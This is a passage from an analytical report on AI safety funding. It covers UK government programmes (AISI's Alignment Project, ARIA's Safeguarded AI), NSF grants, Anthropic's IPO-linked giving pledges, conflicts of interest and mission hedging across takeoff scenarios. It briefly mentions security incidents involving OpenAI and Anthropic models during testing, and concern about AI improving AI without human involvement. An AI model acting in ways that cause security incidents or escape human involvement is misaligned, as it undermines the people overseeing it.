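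The fund started with a little over £15 million. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, publicly appealed for outside funders because about 100 applications looked very promising and the fund was £13–17 million short. New partners then contributed £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

Canada and Australia also contribute to the Alignment Project. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, supports four projects through it at up to $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year. To the extent that these governments rely on AISI's reviewers, they add money without separately judging which projects to fund.

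AISI also runs smaller schemes. Its Challenge Fund has £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, and makes grants of £50,000 to £200,000. Applicants must propose research that wouldn't happen otherwise, which should limit how often the fund pays for work a philanthropist would have funded. An older scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, supports 20 projects on what could go wrong as hospitals, banks and energy grids come to rely on AI.

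### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research, started its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. ARIA originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through verifiable "gatekeeper" systems.

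The plan included a single £18 million grant to one organization to develop specialized AI for the purpose. ARIA paid a handful of teams to write full proposals by 1 October 2025 and let anyone else apply by the same deadline. It then cancelled the competition. David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. When he told colleagues that he would probably choose no winner, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

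ARIA next dropped a second phase of real-world applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams had won first-phase funding, two of them led by Oxford researchers. The teams could finish their existing projects, but only a few might get extensions. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes this change also to the pace of AI progress. The original plan had assumed that developers might not make the riskiest AI openly available, and ARIA now considers that assumption false.

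Dalrymple has since become an adviser to the programme. His successor, Ammann, set out a new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The plan moves the £18 million into tools that let AI systems write software and other designs along with proofs that they are correct. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* lists awards of £2.5–3.5 million for teams that build secure products, which another team tries to break into. The programme ends in late 2027.

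ARIA has documented more clearly than most funders how a changed view of AI progress changed its grants. That view concerned how fast AI was improving, not how long takeoff would last. ARIA's plan had assumed slower progress than occurred, the same kind of mistake that Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund made. Public funding didn't prevent the error in this programme, but ARIA admitted it publicly and moved the money.

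The programme also drew on the same sources as the private funders. Dalrymple cited METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and Ammann cites both METR and Epoch AI, whose listed donations come almost entirely from Coefficient Giving.

### The NSF's partnership with Open Philanthropy

In February 2023 the NSF, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, invited proposals for research on making machine learning systems safe. The call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), set deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024, and NSF has since archived it. The first awards totalled $10.9 million. ExecutiveGov reports that they went to 11 projects, an average of about $1 million each.

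Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF for the programme. If all of that went into the first awards, it provided 46% of the money awarded, which would make the programme barely separate from Open Philanthropy as a source of funding.

The choice of projects looks more independent. Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, reports that members of one robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania took part in two of the winning projects. One was about combining how a system is designed before deployment with how it is adjusted while running. Other winners worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. These are engineering problems, and people can study them without belonging to the AI safety community or holding any view on takeoff.

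Open Philanthropy still helped choose the subject, and research of this kind usually takes years to become useful. But the arrangement shows how a dominant funder could get a second opinion without a new donor, by giving money to an agency whose reviewers it doesn't choose. An agency could run a call for work suited to a particular takeoff speed in the same way.

### What public money adds

Governments plan their budgets further ahead than most private funders do. DSIT, the British science department, planned to give AISI £60 million a year until 2029/30 and to raise ARIA's annual budget from £184 million to £400 million over the same period (DSIT 2025). A crash in AI shares would hit Moskovitz, Tallinn and the OpenAI Foundation together, but would affect these budgets only indirectly, through the economy and tax receipts. However, DSIT warns that it may take money from programmes that underperform.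 AISI's budget also pays for more than 100 technical staff, so only part of it reaches outside researchers.

Governments could fund much more AI safety work than their present programmes do. UK Research and Innovation, the main British research funder and one of the Alignment Project's backers, has a budget of £9.2 billion for 2026/27. That is nearly seven times Manifund's estimate for all AI safety philanthropy in 2026. One per cent of UKRI's budget would be about $124 million, more than Macroscopic plans to give.

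Some public programmes depend on AI wealth. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

Outside reviewers can bring in people a private grantmaker wouldn't think of. AISI said researchers who had never considered alignment were welcome to apply. Its grantees include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who will apply the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of system training will produce.

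As a hedge against shared takeoff assumptions, peer review has much the same weakness as averaging recommenders' scores. A project that only makes sense under an unpopular takeoff speed may score badly. ARIA gives a single programme director far more freedom, which makes unusual bets easier but also lets one person's mistaken forecast shape a whole programme.

Officials also face questions that private grantmakers can avoid. On 30 November 2026 the MP Liam Byrne asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about companies that use AI to improve AI without people involved. Burnham answered by reading from a letter that AISI had sent him the day before (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). AISI wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. It said it was "highly uncertain" how far the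 process would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI with no human involvement.

The letter bears directly on takeoff speed, unlike most funders' public statements. If AISI is as uncertain as it told Burnham, it has a reason to fund preparations for both a fast and a slow takeoff. But the Alignment Project's published selection criteria don't mention takeoff speed, so the letter is better evidence of what AISI believes than of how it chooses grants.

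At its present scale, government funding would do little to reduce the field's error even if its takeoff assumptions were completely independent of private funders'. If all private funders had identical views on takeoff, and the Alignment Project's £27 million came from a funder with equally accurate but unrelated views, that money would reduce the variance of the field's error by about 4%. A new $200 million funder with similarly independent views would reduce it by 18%.

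### Time from application to payment

These programmes' decision times are closer to those of private funders than critics of public funding often expect. Slow decisions would matter most in a fast takeoff.

| Grant or programme | Time to a decision |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | 6 weeks from first conversation |
| AISI's Challenge Fund, as planned | 8–10 weeks |
| Alignment Project, as planned | 8–10 weeks |
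| Alignment Project, until AISI announced the awards | 23 weeks |
| NSF's first round | at most 29 weeks |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund's normal round | 26–35 weeks |

The planned time from deadline to decision for the Alignment Project comes from the timetable in *The Alignment Project*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which listed a deadline of 10 September 2025 and decisions by 19 November. AISI announced the awards on 20 February 2026, although winners may have heard earlier.

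Government grants can take longer to pay out. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the Challenge Fund pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. On the planned timetable, the first money would arrive about 14 to 16 weeks after an application. A university can cover its researchers' salaries until then, but a new nonprofit may have no reserves.

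The gaps between rounds are a bigger problem. The NSF's two deadlines were nearly eight months apart, so a six-month takeoff that began just after the first would have ended before the second. ARIA's current call reduces this risk by accepting applications at any time and reviewing them every quarter, but ARIA can pause the call or make no awards in a given quarter.

ARIA's cancelled competition shows that a public agency can stop a programme quickly, but ARIA took longer to decide what to do instead. Dalrymple described the cancellation in November 2025, and the full new plan came out in May 2026, a gap of roughly six months in which an entire fast takeoff could happen.

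Governments may also wait for visible trouble before they spend. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the package to growing concern after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. Reacting this way would be useful in a slow takeoff, because each serious accident could bring in more money while there was still time to spend it, but in a fast takeoff the worst accident might happen before governments set their next budgets.

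### Changes of name, budget and plan

In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) describes a new emphasis on national security and crime. Research on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals still had a place at AISI, which launched the Alignment Project five months after the renaming and presented such systems as a security risk.

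In October 2025 DSIT planned to cut AISI's annual funding from £66 million to £60 million and hold it there for four years, while inflation would have reduced its value further. A year later a new chancellor, John Healey, added the £120 million, half the total planned for those four years. HM Treasury says the money is for testing, research and technical standards, so outside researchers may not receive much of it.

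The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) grant rounds have been less dependable than its budget. When AISI announced its first 60 alignment grants, it said applications for the next round would open in summer 2026, and its *Our priority research areas* repeated the date. The project's home page, *The Alignment Project*, now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

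Ministers can also change what a publicly funded institute works on. Kyle wanted the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, to concentrate on defence. Its leaders agreed to "step up" that work, which made some people fear for its other research, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*. The institute seemed likely to keep taking direction from the government after Kyle left the post, although ministers insisted it was independent.

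Public money still has some value as a hedge. Elections and ministers' whims are different risks from falling share prices and donors changing their minds, so a field funded by both governments and philanthropists is less likely to lose all its income at once.

Some work probably can't get public money at all. When it launched the Alignment Project, the UK government argued that solving alignment would remove a barrier to AI adoption and help keep Britain competitive. A government with that aim has little reason to fund campaigners who want to halt AI development, or think tanks that attack its policy. If Coefficient Giving withdrew, governments could therefore replace its grants for technical research more easily than its grants for advocacy. But they are still far from replacing even its technical research grants. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists no government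 programme among the principal supporters.

### Shared partners, advisers and staff

Public programmes may repeat philanthropists' mistakes about takeoff if they rely on the same people. The Alignment Project is the best place to check for this overlap because it publishes its backers and advisers. It has 16 backers, including AISI.

| Type of backer | Names |
|---|---|
| Governments and research bodies | AISI, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR, Australia's AI Safety Institute |
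| Technology companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services |
| Philanthropic and venture funders | Schmidt Sciences, AISTOF, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

Coefficient Giving is not among the Alignment Project's listed funders, which is a point in the programme's favour. Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF, both smaller private funders, support the project and give to AI safety elsewhere. Britain's two largest programmes are also connected, because ARIA helps fund the Alignment Project.

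The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) names seven expert advisers who guide the Alignment Project's research focus. One, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, which has received more than $70 million from Coefficient Giving. Another, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. A third, Yoshua Bengio, has the most connections, and his ideas have influenced both British programmes. ARIA named him scientific director of Safeguarded AI, and he founded LawZero, one of the Alignment Project's first grantees. AISI's reviewers and moderation board assessed the proposals, and nothing suggests that Bengio judged LawZero's.

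Sydney Levine, a cognitive scientist, was a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. The other three advisers are a psychologist and two theoretical computer scientists at American universities. On this evidence, the panel is more varied than the staff of a typical AI safety funder, but it still has ties to the field's network.

The connection through staff is closer. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls joining the institute in April 2024 as a research director, later becoming chief scientist, and deciding to leave for family reasons and to start a nonprofit. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant supports that nonprofit, Resolution. Irving planned to remain an adviser to AISI.

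Two founders of Resolution, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and other researchers there also came from AISI's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project and, with Irving, reviewed the 800 applications. Some of the people who helped decide which alignment research deserved public money therefore now decide how to spend the largest private grant in the field. If they are wrong about which research will be ready in time, the same mistake could affect both public and private funding.

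Irving's expectations are on record only for timelines. In a summary of an interview, Reed reports that Irving thinks superintelligence will arrive in roughly two to three years.

Public bodies can also influence private funders. Irving once believed that most useful safety research had to happen inside AI companies, but called this "a bad take" after working at AISI. Irving came to think that company researchers had settled on a narrow range of strategies, partly through groupthink, and that independent organizations might find strategies that work. Coefficient Giving is now funding a test of that idea, so a public institute has already added some variety to a private funder's portfolio.

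But the transfer may have weakened the public programme. AISI hasn't said why it dropped the summer round, but an obvious possible reason is that it lost several of the people who ran the first one. The extra £120 million could pay for replacements if AISI can find people with the same expertise whom Coefficient Giving's grantees don't also want to hire.

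## Giving by AI companies, founders and employees

Anthropic, its founders and its staff have promised nearly 2,000 times as much to charity and other public purposes as the four main government programmes have committed to AI safety. The promises are in shares, which most of the donors can't sell or give away yet, and nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety.

### What Anthropic and its people have promised

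Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $87.64 on 23 November.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. They hold roughly 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), so the pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's filing for the listing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. The founders haven't decided when they will give or to whom. If they keep the promise in full, they will still own shares worth about $28 billion.

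Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company at the end of June, into a new Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026).

Employees are the third source. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme in which the company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Canelakes cites an estimate that staff have pledged $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with another $53 billion. Those figures assume a share price of $95, but the table converts everything to the offer price.

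| Promise | Value at $83 a share | Status | When the shares can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | Revocable | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has contributed the shares | No timetable for grants |
| Employees' pledges and the match | $66 billion | Pledged under the company scheme | Mostly by mid-May 2027 |

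The total is about $250 billion, a sixth of Anthropic's value at the listing. It changes quickly. The founders' pledge rose from $79 billion in October, at the price of the last private funding round, to about $118 billion by 23 November.

The dates in the last column come from lock-ups, agreements that stop existing shareholders from selling soon after a listing. Most holders have to wait up to 180 days and the founders up to 365, though the timing of the company's financial results could shorten both periods. Even after May, the money may take a while to reach charities. Many employees will probably use donor-advised funds, which let a donor take the tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later. The law doesn't require these funds to pay out anything in a given year.

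### How much of it is for AI safety

Anthropic has already committed smaller sums in cash or services: $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Of this $440 million, only the $40 million is clearly for AI safety, and it counts as political spending rather than charity.

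The Public Benefit Fund may not change this much. Anthropic says its AI safety research stays inside the company because that work has commercial as well as public value. The only use for the fund it discusses in detail is helping workers displaced by AI. Anthropic also rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which excludes some of the advocacy that Good Ventures has been reluctant to support. The fund could still pay for outside technical research, but Anthropic hasn't said it will.

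The OpenAI Foundation's grants are also small relative to its assets. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025 and larger than the Gates Foundation's endowment, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). The AI resilience grants it was finalizing in June equal about 0.1% of that amount, and Manifund's estimate of its 2026 giving to AI safety equals about 0.2%.

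Anthropic's employees will choose their own causes. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found charities for cash transfers and wild animal research preparing for their gifts. The US treasury secretary said at least one co-founder would give to a government savings scheme for children. But the sums are so large that AI safety could receive a lot of money without being anyone's main cause. If employees and the company match together paid out 10% of their $66 billion each year, and 15% of that went to AI safety, the field would gain about another $1 billion a year, as much as Coefficient Giving is expected to provide in 2026.

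### The projection of $37–40 billion a year

Forecasts that AI wealth will add $37–40 billion a year to philanthropy are based on one calculation. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. Spending a tenth of that each year gives $37 billion. In an interview with Smith, Berger rounded this to "$40-ish billion" and compared it to four or five Gates Foundations.

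The assets look about right so far, since Anthropic's promises and the OpenAI Foundation's stake add up to $380 billion, but the timing looks worse. Huo (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, that OpenAI has put off its listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called a listing "ill-advised" (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). A foundation can sell shares in a private company, but it has to find buyers.

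The 10% spending rate is also optimistic. US law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% a year and sets no minimum for donor-advised funds or for a company-owned fund like Anthropic's. The table shows how much the estimate depends on these assumptions.

| Assets included | Total | Yearly giving at 10% | Yearly giving at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promises and the OpenAI Foundation's stake | $380 billion | $38 billion | $19 billion |
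| Anthropic's promises only | $250 billion | $25 billion | $12 billion |
| The same without the founders' revocable pledge | $137 billion | $14 billion | $7 billion |

These figures cover all causes. A twentieth of $37 billion would double AI safety philanthropy, as would about a quarter of the figure at the bottom of the table. Either way, the field would need people to assess the projects. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

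### Many donors from a few employers

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so if half of them give, roughly 2,650 people will decide where the money goes. If they gave $1 billion a year to AI safety on top of the funding Manifund estimates for 2026, and each chose grants separately, the Herfindahl index would fall from 0.33 to 0.14, equivalent to seven equal funders. If they all followed Coefficient Giving's recommendations, and we grouped the money by adviser, the index would rise to 0.51, equivalent to two.

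Berger doesn't expect the second outcome. He told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he has basically no idea how much it will receive, because the donors are individuals. In a July discussion that Pollard quotes, he said there was plenty of room for other organizations and he didn't expect his own to be overwhelmingly dominant.

Employees also know things that other donors don't, because they use models before the public can and see how much those models speed up AI research. This is some of the best early evidence about takeoff speed. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in coding speed, far above METR's lowest result. The staff may have noticed a real speedup that outsiders will only learn about later. They may also be overestimating, as people often do when judging their own productivity, in which case thousands of them are making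 the same mistake for the same reason.

Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. The company has since grown to more than 5,000 people, so its newer staff are presumably more varied, but the matching scheme gives them less weight. Canelakes cites an estimate that the company adds an average of 2.3 shares for each one pledged. If every pledged share is matched at one of the two rates, people on the higher rate own about two-thirds of the pledged stock and will direct nearly four-fifths of the money once the match is included. Most of the money will therefore probably come from the employees who most resemble existing AI safety funders.

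People also move between these organizations. Carlsmith led Open Philanthropy's research on takeoff and other AI questions before joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to run its work on disease. A new donor who asked all three organizations for advice would therefore hear from people who had worked together for years. Neither move proves that the organizations agree about takeoff, and Trefethen's job has little to do with it.

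There are also signs of real disagreement. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's offices and demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human involvement. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic "is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

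But this dispute is mostly about what AI companies should do. People have little reason to demand a ban on self-improving AI unless they think it could happen soon and move quickly. Muehlhauser reported that many employees of leading companies expect AI to take over AI research within a year or two, so the protesters and the employees may have similar expectations about takeoff but disagree about whether to continue. Even the heads of the two rival companies, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for a slowdown in September.

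If that is right, gifts from AI company staff would add variety to the field's strategies but little to its assumptions about takeoff speed. Preparations for a slow takeoff might get a smaller share of the new money than they get of current funding. Similarly, a separate foundation for each of Anthropic's seven co-founders would diversify those assumptions only if some founders hired people who disagreed with them about takeoff speed and let those people choose the grants.

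### Paying for scrutiny of one's own company

AI safety groups test AI companies' models, investigate their accidents and lobby for laws that would constrain them. A donor who owns shares in one of those companies could lose money if a grantee does this work well.

The OpenAI Foundation has the largest conflict of interest. It can appoint OpenAI's board (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*), and nearly all of its wealth is OpenAI stock. If a group it funded published a finding that lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose $1.3 billion, ten times the total of the AI resilience grants it was preparing in June. The Foundation wouldn't necessarily suppress such a finding, and its directors could use their control of the company to act on it, which no other funder can do.

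Anthropic's fund has a different problem because the company owns it outright and would be both choosing the grants and under scrutiny. The economist Sarah Wolfolds told AFP that with this structure "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". Anthropic has said it will report on the fund's activities and publish more about its governance in the coming months.

Most employees and founders who give will keep some of their shares, so they will still have a financial stake in their company. So will charities that keep the shares they receive. Anthropic matches employees' gifts with Class N shares, which carry no vote on general matters (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). A charity holding them would benefit from a higher share price but couldn't vote for more caution. The founders together control 50.1% of the general vote, and each can give away 98% of the Class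 A shares they held at the listing and still help decide how to cast that vote. A separate trust elects four of the seven directors, which limits the founders' power but doesn't give the charities any more.

Rivalry between companies creates a less obvious conflict of interest. When Redwood helped OpenAI investigate the Hugging Face attack, Redwood's largest known funder was Coefficient Giving, whose main donor had been an early investor in Anthropic and an observer on its board. Harsh findings about OpenAI could have helped Anthropic. There is no evidence that this influenced Redwood, and OpenAI knew who funded Redwood when it chose them. But a company that disliked a future report could use such a connection to discredit it.

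A safety group that takes most of its money from Anthropic's staff may find Republican officials harder to persuade, whatever its views on takeoff. Olson reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticized effective altruism, and a former White House official has mocked Anthropic's leaders for how they think about charity.

The cleanest safeguard funders have tried is to refuse money from the companies and their staff, as Astralis does, but the field would lose most of its new money if everyone did this. Moskovitz and Tuna took a milder step in early 2025, when they moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. Their spokesman, quoted by Jacobine, declined to name the nonprofit. Whoever runs it still has an interest in the share price, and outsiders can't check which grantees it supports. Despite the stake, Moskovitz said on the day of the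 listing that Anthropic and its competitors should "slow down and stop racing".

A better safeguard for most grants is to let someone else choose them, as OpenAI did when it contributed to the Alignment Project. Donors could also pay for several years in advance, in cash, so that a grantee wouldn't risk its next instalment by publishing bad news. A group that evaluates one company's models could limit how much it accepts from that company's shareholders, as many grantees already try to do with Coefficient Giving. None of these measures would make the donors' beliefs about takeoff more varied, though independent reviewers from outside the field might.

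### When the money depends on AI shares

Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This is already partly true in 2026. Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund account for about $1.3 billion of the roughly $1.85 billion in funding that Manifund expects, and the main donors behind all three have wealth tied to AI companies. If a crash led the three funders to halve their giving, the field would lose 36% of its funding.

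Coefficient Giving's exposure to Anthropic's share price is unclear, because outsiders cannot confirm whether Good Ventures is the nonprofit that received Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake. If it is, Good Ventures' budget will partly follow that price. If another nonprofit holds the stake, Coefficient Giving may be better protected against a fall, but it would also gain less from a rise.

A crash wouldn't necessarily force every funder to cut back. If the OpenAI Foundation's stake lost 90% of its value, the remaining $13 billion would cover 52 years of AI safety grants at the rate Manifund expects for 2026. A crash would sooner hurt funders that already spend a large part of their assets each year, and groups that had hired staff expecting gifts in 2027. Open Philanthropy raised its bar for grants when its assets halved in 2022, even though it still had billions.

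Tallinn considers the link between the value of AI shares and AI safety funding an advantage, because his wealth should grow when the world most needs his giving. The general argument, known as mission hedging, is that donors should own assets that gain value when the problem they want to solve gets worse. If AI stalls, the donor has less money but also less to worry about.

In a made-up example, a donor can hold cash or AI shares. There is an even chance that AI booms and the shares rise by half, or that it stalls and they fall by half. The shares earn nothing on average, so an investor would have no reason to take the risk. But if an extra dollar does three times as much good in a boom as in a stall when the donor spends the same total in each, and the benefit of spending grows with its logarithm, the donor would do the most good by putting everything into shares. A fund of $100 million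 would become $150 million in a boom and $50 million in a stall, which matches the 3:1 difference in need. On average, this does as much good as keeping cash and having a 14% larger budget.

The result depends on when money is most useful and how risky the shares are. The table compares holding only AI shares with holding only cash.

| When an extra dollar does more good | Shares rise or fall by 50% | Shares rise or fall by 90% |
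|---|---|---|
| Three times as much in a boom | Like a 14% larger budget | Like a 9% smaller budget |
| The same in both | Like a 13% smaller budget | Like a 56% smaller budget |
| Three times as much in a stall | Like a 34% smaller budget | Like a 79% smaller budget |

If the shares were very risky, a donor who held only those shares would do worse than one who held cash, even if money were three times as useful in a boom. Holding 56% in shares and 44% in cash would restore the full 14% gain. Mission hedging is therefore a reason for donors to keep some of their AI shares, but usually not all of them. Anthropic's founders and early staff have the opposite problem from the investor in the example, because they start with almost everything in one company and can't sell for months.

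Anthropic's fund has an unusually strong version of this hedge. According to a report that Canelakes cites, the baseline for adding more shares is the $83 offer price. If the price rose 50% to $124.50 and the board added another 2% of the company, the fund would more than double, from $70 billion to about $148 billion. The board doesn't have to add the shares, though, and if the price halved, the fund would shrink to $35 billion.

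### Takeoffs that would leave the field short

Mission hedging works only if AI companies' shares rise with the need for safety work, and early enough for donors to spend the gains. The table gives examples of cases that would meet this condition and cases that wouldn't.

| What happens | AI-linked money | What the field would lack |
|---|---|---|
| AI booms and takeoff is slow | Grows for years | Grantmakers and good projects |
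| Takeoff is fast and starts in December 2026 | Large on paper, but mostly locked up | Cash |
| AI stalls for years, then takeoff is slow | Shrinks, then recovers | Staff at first, with time to rebuild |
| AI stalls for years, then takeoff is fast | Shrinks, then recovers too late | Trained people and tested methods |
| Other companies lead the takeoff | Falls or grows slowly | Money throughout |
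| A serious accident leads to strict limits on AI | Falls suddenly | Money to learn from the accident |

Most forecasts of new AI wealth assume a slow takeoff during a boom. Donors would then have several years to sell shares, hire advisers and correct their first mistakes. The field wouldn't be short of funds, but it might still struggle to find enough people who could spend the money well.

A response to a fast takeoff would be much harder to fund out of shares. If a six-month takeoff began in mid-December 2026, most employees couldn't sell or give away their shares until a month before it ended, and many of the founders' shares would still be locked up five months after that. Only funders with cash could respond. They could prepare by making emergency grants now and asking employees to repay them once the lock-up ends, although the employees couldn't guarantee what their shares would be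 worth.

The worst case combines long timelines with a fast takeoff. Suppose AI progress slows in 2028, investors lose interest and AI shares fall by 80%. Safety groups shrink, students choose other careers, and donors conclude that the danger was exaggerated. In mid-2033 progress resumes, and within six months AI far exceeds human ability. Share prices might recover in weeks, but a doctoral programme that closed in 2029 couldn't produce any researchers in time. In this scenario, a dollar does more good in the stall than in a boom, and holding AI shares does the most damage.

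Donors who own the wrong company would have a problem in either kind of takeoff. Most of the promised money depends on Anthropic and OpenAI, so if a Chinese developer or Google took the lead, AI could advance quickly while the donors' wealth fell. Anthropic's share price already sometimes moves differently from its industry's. Canelakes reports that on 23 November the Nasdaq rose by about 6% after Jensen Huang returned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Anthropic fell by 1.4%. This is only one day's evidence, but a donor who wants to hedge against AI progress would be safer holding shares in many AI companies and their suppliers than shares in an employer.

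Accidents could also break the link. In a slow takeoff, the public might respond to a serious accident by demanding strict limits on AI. Those limits could reduce the value of AI companies just when researchers had the most to learn from the accident. Government funding might then rise, as it did in Britain after the security incidents of 2026.

Donors could cover most of these cases by selling some shares once their lock-ups end and keeping the proceeds in assets unrelated to AI. Running the field at its 2026 size for five years would cost about $9.3 billion, less than 4% of what Anthropic, its founders and its staff have promised. The money would do the most good if its managers were required to spend it during a stall, when few people would expect a fast takeoff and the donors might want to use it for something else.
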